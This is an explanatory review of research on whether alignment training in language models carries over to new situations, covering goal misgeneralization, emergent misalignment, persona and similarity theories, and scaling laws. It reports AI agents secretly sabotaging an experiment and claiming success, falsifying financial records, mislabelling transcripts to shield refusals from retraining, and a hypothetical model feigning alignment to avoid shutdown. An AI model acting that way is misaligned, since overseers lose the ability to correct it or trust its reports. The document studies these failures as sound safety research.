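# When does alignment training generalize beyond its training distribution? An open problem

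## The question and the two failures that raised it

Alignment training is any training meant to make an AI model behave as its developers intend. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually undergo it after pretraining, in which they learn to predict a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, in which a person or program rates the results of the model's actions and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Either way, the training covers a limited set of situations. People then use the model in other situations, and there is no accepted theory for predicting when the good behaviour will persist in them.

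The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project and publishes a list of problems it would like researchers to solve. In the "Generalisation and Inductive Bias" section of *Learning Theory*, one part of that list, AISI asks when "neural networks that appear aligned on the training distribution stop generalising that alignment" to new situations. Its examples of what could go wrong are a model that reverts to a substitute goal, leaks private information or produces deceptive answers.

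### Why the training data cannot settle it

AISI thinks the question is hard because infinitely many functions match any set of training data and diverge elsewhere. For example, if a function f(x) passes through the training points at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for every number c, because the added term is zero at each of those points. At any other x, the two functions can differ by any amount, depending on c. A neural network is also a function from inputs to outputs, and its training data likewise fix its behaviour only at the inputs they contain.

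A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these functions over others that fit equally well. AISI traces it to many design choices, among them the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's internal numbers), the architecture, how developers split text into units, and the curriculum (the choice and order of training material). AISI holds that these biases, not the error on the training data, govern how a model acts once people use it. That is slightly too strong, because the data determine which functions fit, and a few well-chosen examples can rule out a whole family of bad ones.

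Suppose a developer trains a model only on chat. The training distribution, which is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs, is typed conversation. Later the developer gives the model tools to send email, run code or move money. Situations that involve these tools are out of distribution, meaning the training distribution does not cover them. Trained behaviour generalizes if it persists in situations that were not in the training data. For example, the model might still decline to do harm when it has a payment tool. At least two rules fit the chat examples perfectly: "do not help with harm" and "when somebody types a harmful request, type a refusal". The second is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wanted, and it does not limit what the model does with the tool.

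Something close to this happened to a real model. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that the great majority of its alignment data for Claude 4 had been ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but it was not enough for Agentic Misalignment, a test in which a model works with tools and has an opportunity to act against the people it works for. Anthropic considered two other explanations, that the alignment data were themselves faulty and that some other part of training had generalized badly. It concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible, and that Claude had reverted to what it learned in pretraining in situations the safety training did not cover.

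The gap had not closed by October 2026. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a benchmark of 2,304 prompts in matched triples, found that refusal in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls. It counts only the triples in which a model refused the request in chat, so a model that seldom refuses anything cannot distort the score. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar failure in current frontier models that control a robot. Its samples are small and each task has a single wording, but models probably refuse more often when they recognize a test, so the true refusal rate may be even lower.

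### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers had shown the same kind of failure years earlier in simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

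Reaching the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, and the agent had learned to go right. To test whether it had instead learned to go to the wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached one.

A success score can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that such an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran into the coin on its way instead of seeking it out.

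Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The original 100,000 levels had also varied in layout and obstacles, but that variety only taught the agent how to get through a level, not whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end.

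The 2% figure is not a general recipe. In a maze game by the same researchers, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent again learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which surprised them somewhat. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive bias of the network and its training method, and the researchers discovered it by running the test.

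Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both. They add that these conditions are not sufficient, since the agent may still learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn a proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often.

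*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure in terms that also apply outside games and reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short fine-tune. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition excludes models that simply break, and it doesn't require a model to have an inner desire or a stored representation of a goal. It does require the training signal to have been correct, because rewarding the wrong thing is a separate problem called specification gaming.

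In their language-model example, they gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 and first asks the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher behaved correctly on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered only after the user had told it, even though the prompt instructed it to give the value once all variables were known. This behaviour fits the goal "ask the user at least one question, then answer", which agrees with the intended goal except when there are no unknowns. The ten dialogues in the prompt stood in for training data, and the model's weights never changed.

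Failures in real products are harder to diagnose. Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store despite being trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps it had learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then did the same for harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. In that case the training signal was at fault and the definition does not apply. One can check a game's reward by reading its code, but a comparable check is often unavailable for human ratings, so many failures of deployed models will be ambiguous in the same way.

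### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described a failure that looks like the reverse, and a version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

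The rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found bad answers in 20% of samples on 8 questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the safer guide to how the model behaved in general. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that keeps gibberish out of the count.

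Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment, which matters more than either number. They fine-tuned on practically identical vulnerable code, but changed the requests to ask for it as teaching material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Only the apparent purpose of the code differed, so the code alone cannot have caused the misalignment to spread. An account of generalization that considers only the outputs a model learns to produce, and not their context, cannot explain this result.

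The control may not hold everywhere. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 400 answers for each fine-tuned model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the reverse of the expected difference. The expected difference did appear in a finer measurement, where the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers harder than the first step on the teaching version, though only by about 7%. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model of modest size, with a different judge from the original, and misalignment was rare in all the fine-tuned models.

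The CoinRun and insecure-code results are hard to explain together. In CoinRun, the training signal was right, but the intended goal didn't carry over to levels that differed in a single respect. In the coding experiment, the training examples were bad, and the bad behavior spread to subjects the examples never covered. The idea that networks learn narrow habits explains only the first result, and the idea that they learn broad dispositions explains only the second. The systems also differ. The CoinRun agent learned from scratch, while the language model had already trained on a vast amount of text before it saw its 6,000 examples, which may be why the behavior spread so broadly. But a theory meant to guide alignment training has to explain both kinds of failure, because developers of language models face both.

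People sometimes confuse the two failures. *ClawSafety* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, cites emergent misalignment in support of the hypothesis that safety training in chat does not fully transfer to work with tools. There is good evidence for that hypothesis, but emergent misalignment is not part of it, because the wide spread of bad behaviour does not show that good behaviour fails to spread. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Plaut that safety training in language-model agents persists after further training for helpfulness. Successes like this need explaining too. Researchers have proposed three broad kinds of answer: that training selects a character, that generalization follows similarity to the training data, and that one must derive generalization from stated assumptions.

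### What the funder is asking for

AISI complains that most current explanations of such failures are "post-hoc stories", for example that a model latched onto a brittle shortcut. It wants "quantitative theories that could have predicted failure in advance". For CoinRun, such a theory would use the network, training method and levels to predict, before any test, that the agent will run to the right, and what share of training levels need a moved coin to prevent this. For the insecure code, it would predict that presenting the code as teaching material removes most of the effect, and in which models it won't.

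Goal misgeneralization means that training can yield a goal other than the intended one, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea "does not predict in advance" which goal will result. Their examples also do not show how often this failure occurs, because they designed many of the examples to display it.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which even wide testing could not replace a theory. Two very capable models act identically throughout training. One does its task as intended. The other pursues a different goal but understands that people may shut it down if it misbehaves, so it behaves well for as long as that risk lasts. AISI treats this as the worst case too, and regards understanding and steering inductive bias as the most practical way to prevent it. It also lists smaller questions that look more tractable, such as how much a model's generalization depends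 on the random numbers with which training starts, and whether one can put an upper limit on how fast further fine-tuning erodes safety constraints.

The Alignment Project funds some work on this question. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Ministers announced the first grants, to 60 projects in 8 countries, on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The grants cover learning theory and many other fields, including economics and cognitive science. One that bears directly on inductive bias went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on an optimiser whose behaviour follows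 a known probability distribution, so that researchers could predict which solutions training is likely to reach.

In February, AISI and the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But AISI now says on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

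## The view that training selects a character

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue novels, interviews and forum arguments, which it can do well only if it represents what the people in them want, know and tend to do. The pretrained model can produce a great many characters, or personas, each a consistent pattern of behaviour. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that its traits largely explain how a chatbot behaves. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. On the character view, fine-tuning a model on insecure code changes its answers about unrelated subjects because someone who secretly puts security holes into other people's code is probably untrustworthy in other matters too.

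This view gives a rule for predicting generalization. Training on an example with input x and answer y should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x with y, even on subjects the training distribution does not cover. The rule also applies to odder cases than insecure code. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds later stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have.

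### Training as evidence about a character

One strict version of the view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each training example is evidence about who is speaking. With two candidate characters, one reckless and one careful, the rule is:

odds of reckless after training = odds before × (likelihood ratio of answer 1) × (likelihood ratio of answer 2) × …

The likelihood ratio of an answer is the probability that the reckless character would give it divided by the probability that the careful one would.

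Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reckless character starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and is twice as likely as the careful character to give each bad answer in the training data. Ten such answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, raising them to 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. If every request instead asks for the insecure code as teaching material, the careful character would supply it as readily as the reckless one. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1, so the reckless character stays at 1% however many examples there are.

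That matches the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which the teaching frame removed most of the misalignment. Developers can use the same effect on purpose through inoculation prompting, in which they rewrite a training request to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour then no longer counts as a sign of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

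On this view, if an honest character and a scheming one are equally likely to politely refuse a harmful request, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and training on more such refusals will not favour the honest one. Good training examples therefore have to be ones that the wrong characters would be unlikely to produce.

If the arithmetic is taken literally and each example counts as independent evidence, the thousands of examples in the insecure-code experiment should make the reckless character almost certain. Yet only a small share of the fine-tuned model's answers were bad. A defender can answer that even a reckless character doesn't give a terrible answer to every question, and that each new conversation is further evidence about who is speaking. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how to calculate the ratios for a real model, so the view can be used to predict the direction of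 a change but not its size.

Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with coin flips. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. In 88% of the model's continuations, the coin landed on the side that selected the dice problem, and in 1% it landed on the other side. With the underlying pretrained model, each side typically came up about half the time. The user was flipping the coin, so if training had changed only the Assistant character, the model's continuations should not have favoured either side. The possible explanations they give include that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, and that the model itself has acquired preferences.

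### Evidence that good behaviour spreads too

Developers want good behaviour to spread the way bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. The most detailed evidence that it can comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to fix the failures that Claude 4 showed in Agentic Misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three scenarios in which a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

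Their first attempt was to train on near-copies of the test, about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always declined the bad option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers the assistant still declined every time but tended to explain its values, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The character view explains the difference well. An assistant that ignores an opportunity for blackmail may be decent or may not have noticed it, but one that explains why blackmail would be wrong is harder to confuse with a bad character.

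In the next dataset, which looked much less like the test, a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice led to a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, as good a result as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. If training helped only in proportion to how closely the examples resembled the test, the near-copies should have worked better.

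In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The character the advice conveyed seems to have mattered more than its subject.

The character view also predicts that a model can learn how the Assistant behaves from documents that describe it. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model then used German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Kutasov and colleagues applied this idea to alignment through synthetic document training, which uses machine-written articles or stories instead of example conversations. Training on articles about the constitution and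 stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to a particular character.

Some of the results from Kutasov and colleagues fit this view less well. They took ordinary chat exercises for reinforcement learning, varied the background instructions and added descriptions of tools that were never needed. Behaviour on the test improved faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same. Unused tools reveal very little about character, so a simpler explanation is that the exercises had become more like the test, where the model does have tools. They also found that models trained on the documents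 gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can know the intended character without fully adopting it. And they are not sure whether the stories worked because of the healthy psychology they tried to portray, or whether stories about any AI that was kind might have worked too.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

All of that comes from one company's models and methods, so similar results from a competitor are valuable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports such results. The researchers generated conversations in twelve fields, such as law, engineering and health, and rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning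 data, while a baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data only. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently of the training data, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three regressions.

Because the training data covered twelve fields, some of this improvement could come from overlap with the evaluations. The researchers therefore trained another model with only health conversations in the 5%, again rewarding beneficial behaviour. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average. On one of them, which uses coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But on a general test of misalignment taken from Betley and colleagues, the gain was 3.7 points and could easily have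 been chance. When the researchers instead left health and science out of the 5%, the model still improved on health evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations alone could explain the improvement. They reused the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of beneficial traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the one rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven, so the reward was essential. They report no such control for the health-only model, which differs from its baseline in both conversations and reward, but the result for all twelve fields makes it unlikely that health conversations alone would have been enough.

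The trained model also refused more often than the baseline on the alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%), and frequent refusals can make a model look well aligned. But refusals don't fully explain its higher scores, because it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where both models answered.

The training and the tests may have been less different than they seem, since admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis and admitting that a program fails its tests are both forms of honesty. The researchers accept this and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies may underlie many kinds of aligned behaviour. A defender of the character view would call the shared tendency an honest character, but one could equally say that the model learned a feature common to both situations. The health-only experiment cannot distinguish between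 these descriptions.

The same paper contains what may be the best statistical argument against a single good character. If models had such a character to varying degrees, those that did well on one alignment evaluation should usually do well on the others. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, the mean rank correlation was only 0.107, where 1 means that two evaluations rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. It fell to 0.063 after the researchers controlled for general ability. They interpret the 0.107 as support for shared tendencies, since randomly shuffled scores almost always gave between −0.019 and 0.029, but the correlation is still small. The single pattern that best summarized the scores accounted for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15 to 21% in shuffled data, and left most of the variation unexplained.

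Proponents of the view have two good replies. First, all 13 models come from one company and may have similar characters, which would leave little variation to measure. Second, a character can be honest but reckless, so the view doesn't require good traits to occur together. But the second reply weakens the view's forecasts. Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, and predicting that would have required knowing beforehand which traits occur together.

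### Evidence from inside a model

If training selects among characters that a model already has, researchers should be able to find some trace of them before fine-tuning starts. Nadaf looked for one in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then had it process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the model's internal activity while processing it came from the description of the speaker.

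Nadaf extracted the four main directions of difference from many such pairs, which together define a subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space. Four unrelated fields, including code, gave strongly overlapping subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 657 times the overlap expected from random subspaces. Nadaf saved the shared subspace before fine-tuning any model to be misaligned.

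Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time while the text stayed coherent. An earlier study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment, but they identified it by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf's subspace existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice, so that fine-tuning cannot have created it.

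But removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to teach, as a measure of bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to give bad advice, that alone could explain why bad behaviour did not spread, and Nadaf says the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The addition experiment avoids this problem, but its result is less surprising, since adding directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one should make answers more reckless. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the rest may have other causes.

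Nadaf studied only one model, and it had already had alignment training, so the subspace may come from that training, whereas the character view holds that it comes from pretraining. The same model's judged answers showed no benefit from the teaching frame. The Bayesian account predicts that benefit, so its absence counts against the character view as well as limiting the experiment.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice in one field, then measured how often they gave unsafe answers in that field and in others. For each pair of fields, the two rates followed nearly the same curve in most of the models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. A curve fitted to four models predicted the fifth with moderate success, explaining a median of 67% of the variation. The Bayesian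 story gives no such quantitative prediction, but this one comes from fitting data and not from any premise about characters.

A neural network processes its input in successive layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. Once the model had learned the behaviour well, this was true even at equal rates of unsafe advice in the trained field. The character view does not predict this difference, because the training examples, and therefore the evidence about the speaker, were the same in both cases. Perhaps the model settles on a character before the last three layers, but nobody has shown this. An explanation would also need to account for flattery, which spread almost equally whichever layers were trained.

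### New failures in frontier agents

The newest models still misbehave despite the improved training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces. The researchers looked for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their rates show that a failure recurs but can't be used to compare the safety of different companies' models.

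In one scenario, an AI company wants to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran the experiments, had objected. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros so that the procedure did nothing, then reported success. In a second scenario, the founder of a failing company wants to conceal a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In a third, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee take a safety concern outside the company after managers had told Claude to drop the matter.

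The fourth kind is the most informative here, because the experiment was tightly controlled. A Claude model had to label transcripts by whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused, for instance to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 85.6% of the time. When it was told that the opposite label would have that effect, the rate was 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. Both models came after Anthropic adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*.

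This behavior is compatible with the character view. The false labels protected refusals that the models' reasoning described as right, and a principled person with too little respect for procedure might act the same way. On that reading, training did select a character, and its ethics generalized to a situation where the developers wanted accuracy and obedience to the rules. The sabotage and the coaching look similar. The remedy would be to train a character that refuses openly and leaves the decision to people, as already set out in Claude's constitution.

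The fraud scenario is harder for this view to explain. Across runs, GPT-5.5 altered the records, refused to continue, or secretly warned the investors from the founder's own laptop, and these actions are hard to attribute to one character. A defender can say that training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that small differences between runs bring out different ones. Lynch and colleagues also found that models generally assisted wrongdoing when they had failed to notice the harm, which is compatible with a good but inattentive character. Each reply is plausible, but if every result can be assigned to some character afterwards, the view makes no predictions. To test it properly, researchers would have to describe the character from the training data alone and forecast the labels before running the experiment.

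### Behaviour that belongs to no character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains everything a model does, and they describe one way it might not. Suppose a model can produce two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is deceived even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened. An audit of the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

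They expect this kind of problem to become more likely as developers do more reinforcement learning, because longer training gives a model more chances to acquire goals that don't come from any character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that selecting a character has worked well so far, but argues that the theory is incomplete even for present models and risky to rely on for superintelligence. Marks and colleagues reply in effect that reinforcement learning grew substantially during 2025 and that they found the view no less useful for predicting what models do. They present this as an intuition, and it concerns models that are now at least a year old.

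## The view that generalization follows similarity to the training data

Anthropic's result with unused tools fits a second view of generalization, that trained behaviour carries over to situations that resemble the training data and fades as the resemblance weakens. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) defend this view for emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the spread of bad behaviour is ordinary generalization, and that one can predict where it will appear by examining the model before the fine-tuning that causes it.

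### Distance inside the model

Similarity is hard to define. Insecure code and a question about boredom, for example, have no subject in common. Li and colleagues therefore measure similarity by how the model processes text. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways produce vectors that point in similar directions.

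Before the bad fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, in one of the middle layers. The average of these vectors is the centre of the training data, c. They obtained a vector a for each test prompt in the same way and calculated its distance from the centre:

distance = 1 − (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

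Li and colleagues tested models on 822 real requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, keeping only requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and GPT-5.4 rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. They then sorted the test prompts by distance from the training prompts, split them into groups of at most 20 and compared the groups' average ratings. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the average rating fell with each more distant group. Before fine-tuning, the correlation for the same models was only −0.07, so the result can't be explained by the training prompts happening to lie near questions that attract bad answers anyway.

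The figure of −0.73 is for groups of prompts, and averaging removes much of the variation between single prompts, so distance must predict the answer to any one prompt less well. The judge's ratings of 200 answers had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with a human's, although random errors would usually hide a trend rather than create one. A more serious worry is that, for the three advice datasets, open-ended requests, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tended to lie closer to the centre. Insecure code showed no strong tendency of this kind, so it provides cleaner evidence.

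Distance also fails to predict the effects of small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, its meaning stayed the same, but the evil rating could change by more than 50 points. The correlations between distance and these changes were only −0.06 to −0.12. They did better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own ratings on the 822 prompts, but fitting it requires the results of the fine-tuning, so it cannot forecast them.

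### Format, and the case against characters

If generalization follows similarity to the training data, the data's format should matter as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises in which a function returns the same wrong facts, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing only the format reduced misaligned answers to ordinary chat questions by 52.5% on average. Training on advice, which looks more like those questions, caused more misalignment than training on code. The character view could also explain this, since a wrong value in a program looks more like a bug than malice, but the similarity view predicts it directly.

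Li and colleagues also use distance to argue that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. They took four models that had not had the bad fine-tuning and instructed them to be evil. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.08, against −0.745 for versions fine-tuned on insecure code. But the correlations behind the first average varied widely, from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced the same trend as the fine-tuning. The comparison is also not quite fair to the persona view. An instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model might have several possible personas, and prompts that resemble the training data might bring out the bad one.

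Li and colleagues' better argument comes from altering a model's activations. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. They found the direction in its activations associated with misalignment, and removing it lowered the rate to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. If both datasets had strengthened the same bad character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the shared subspace that Nadaf found in a Qwen model, though the two experiments used different models and methods.

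### A law for how much behaviour spreads

Distance can rank situations by risk, but a developer would also like to know how often the model will misbehave in them. For this, one can use the curve that Mukherjee and colleagues found between the rate of a behaviour in the trained field (in domain) and its rate in another field (out of domain). The curve becomes a straight line once one converts both rates with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. This function gives the point on a standard normal curve below which a given share of the curve lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 20% becomes about −0.84. The law is:

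Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

Each pair of fields has its own intercept α and slope β, which most of the models roughly share. In the main analysis, the line for each of the 14 pairs of fields had an R² of at least 0.9, so it explained at least 90% of the variation. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found similar lines for the accuracy of classifiers.

Forecasts for a model left out of the fit were better for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), where the median R² was 0.94, than for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the fitted line did worse than always guessing the left-out model's average. This happened mostly where that model's rates hardly varied, as when OLMo learned bad sports advice and then answered questions about cooking.

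Most training settings only move a model along its line. A lower learning rate or a shorter training run reduces the spread of unsafe advice, but mainly because the model learns less of it. Changing which layers are trained can change the line's slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

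As an invented example, suppose two models each give unsafe answers 50% of the time in domain and 20% outside it. The probit of 50% is 0, so the intercept for both is the probit of 20%, or −0.84. Further training then raises both in-domain rates to 84%, a probit of about 1. If the first model has a slope of 0.63, its predicted probit outside the domain is −0.84 + 0.63 = −0.21, or about 42%. If the second has a slope of 0.37, its predicted probit is −0.47, or about 32%, so the behaviour has spread less in the second model even though both learned it equally well.

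Real models can also differ in intercept. But among pairs of training runs with nearly equal in-domain rates of at least 50%, training the last layers still gave a median out-of-domain rate difference of 28 points, with the last layers lower. With sycophancy, the lines for early and late layers were both close to the diagonal, so models flattered users about as often in new fields as in the one they had trained on.

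Another experiment supports the idea that this is ordinary generalization. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave flatter slopes, even though the task has nothing to do with good or bad character.

The law is not yet a theory of similarity. Researchers can fit each line only after the models have been fine-tuned, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not derive the slope from any distance between the fields. If someone could calculate α and β from an untuned model's activations, the two results together would give the kind of advance forecast AISI wants.

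### Why models learn the broad solution

Neither result explains why a model trained on bad financial advice doesn't learn to give only bad financial advice. That narrow solution fits the training data, but so does a broad one in which the model gives harmful answers about everything. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the broad solution is more efficient, meaning that it fits the data better for a given size of change to the model, and more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the model damage it less. This makes intuitive sense, because the narrow solution requires the model to learn not to give harmful answers on other topics, and a dataset made up entirely of financial questions has no examples of that.

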